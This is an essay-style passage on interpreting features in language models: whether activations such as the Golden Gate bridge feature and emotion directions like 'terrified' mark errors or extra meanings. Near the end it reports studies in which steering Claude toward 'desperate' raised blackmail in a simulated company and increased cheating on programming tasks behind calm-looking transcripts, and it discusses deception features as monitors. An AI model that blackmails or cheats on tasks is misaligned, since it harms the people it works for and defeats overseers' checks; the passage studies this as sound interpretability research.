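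*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is harsher. It notes that the researchers' own ratings make the passage at a median activation irrelevant to the bridge, and it estimates by eye from a graph that the label fits fewer than a tenth of the feature's activations. A commenter replies that strong activations should count for more because removing them harms the model's predictions more. Weighting activations by strength can greatly increase the bridge's share. If a feature has 90 activations of strength 1 on other things and 10 of strength 50 on the bridge, the bridge accounts for 10 percent of the activations but about 85 percent of their total strength.

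That is a good reason to mention the bridge in the label. It does not mean that the other 90 activations are mistakes, and for some purposes they matter as much. The post points out that an alarm based on the code-error feature would often go off when there was no error, and that raising the threshold would make it miss real errors.

### When a mistake looks like a second meaning

Suppose that training shaped a direction in an image network to respond to dogs, and that distant foxes at dusk also activate it. The direction may represent only dogs, in which case the network is mistaking the foxes for dogs. But a researcher who compares the direction's activity with the images finds two kinds of input and calls it polysemantic. Methods that look for a perfect match between activity and input cannot allow for such mistakes. They may even lead the researcher to reject the direction the network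 uses for dogs in favour of one that matches dog images more closely but that the network never uses.

On a functional account, what a direction represents depends on what training optimised it to do. But a network could recognise dogs perfectly well using directions that each respond to an odd mixture, such as *dog, distant fox or sofa*, if the responses to things other than dogs cancel out when the directions are combined. Training may therefore have favoured the odd mixture, in which case the direction makes no mistake when it responds to a sofa.

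One could look instead at what the activation leads the network to predict. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that closely resembles the Golden Gate. Suppose the bridge feature is active on a description of the Lisbon bridge and makes the model assign a high probability to "San Francisco" as the next words. If silencing the feature moves the prediction to "Lisbon", we have good evidence of an error. If the model had divided its probability between the two cities, the activation's content might have been *one of these two bridges*, which would be accurate.

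This test needs no training history, so it could also be applied to an accidental duplicate of a trained model. However, it defines correctness by the next word, so a writer's mistakes count as correct.

A researcher who only wants to predict the model's behaviour may not care about the distinction. If every later layer treats foxes as dogs, the researcher can use the label "dog" to predict correctly what the network will do with a fox. The distinction matters more when the researcher has to decide what to repair. If a "deception" feature is active on a harmless joke, the feature may be misrepresenting the joke as a lie, in which case the model needs better training. But if the feature represents jokes as well as lies, the model is working properly and the researcher needs a different monitor.

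Researchers could use small models to test whether any method detects such errors. They could train a model on a noisy signal and penalise a missed A ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The best detector the model could learn would then make many false alarms, but a good method should still identify its content as A.

### Whose fear a "terrified" feature concerns

When a label is an emotion word, there is also the question of whose emotion the feature represents. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion directions from stories and only afterwards checked them against top-activating passages.

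In one experiment, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, and left everything else the same. The "terrified" direction showed no systematic difference in early layers, but in late layers it was more active for the dangerous dose, with a sharp peak just before Claude's reply.

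The direction seems to represent that the situation calls for alarm, or that the reply will express alarm. The words are cheerful in both versions and the user says he feels great, so the direction neither represents him as terrified nor simply responds to frightening language.

Other results count against attributing the fear to Claude. The directions for the present speaker's emotions were much the same whether that speaker was the human or the AI assistant, and remained so when the researchers replaced both with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The directions for the other speaker's emotions were nearly at right angles to these. The model therefore seems to have separate directions for the present speaker and the other speaker, but none specific to itself.

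The activity is also local, following whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. The researchers tried to find a lasting record of a speaker's emotion by training a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or did not mention their feelings. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, which gave the researchers reason not to label it a record of lasting emotion.

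In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the directions represent the concepts of emotions and are not emotional states. In people, the same emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity, while a consistent "fear" direction looks more like a learned meaning. They accept that the directions affect what Claude does. Steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm", by adding to or subtracting from its activations, raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22 to 72 percent. But they say any other feature of the context influences the output in the same way, whereas human fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions.

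The claim that Claude shows no narrowing of attention needs more evidence. A language model performs a calculation with a fixed structure, but how much weight it gives each earlier word depends on its activations, and an emotion direction could change those weights. Even so, a model could represent fear without being in a state of fear.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies to emotion representations four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Use has the strongest support. Zare argues that accuracy has no direct analogue, because a reaction can be appropriate or inappropriate to its situation, but there is no fact for an emotion representation to be correct about.

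This seems right if the feature is a reaction of the model's own. If it represents a character's emotion, there is often a fact about what the character feels, and the model can get it wrong. A story may make it plain that a trembling woman is cold, not afraid, and a model that represents her as terrified has misread the story. Researchers could test for such errors by suppressing the direction and checking whether the model continues the story more accurately.

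The assistant is also a character whose lines the model writes, but its lines can have real effects, such as sending an email. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tasks, though the transcripts could look calm throughout. The direction therefore affected more than the emotional tone of the text. If "terrified" is active just before a reply, a researcher has some evidence about what the assistant will do next. But the same direction can be active when Claude writes a frightened character in a novel, so she has to work out from the context whose fear it is.
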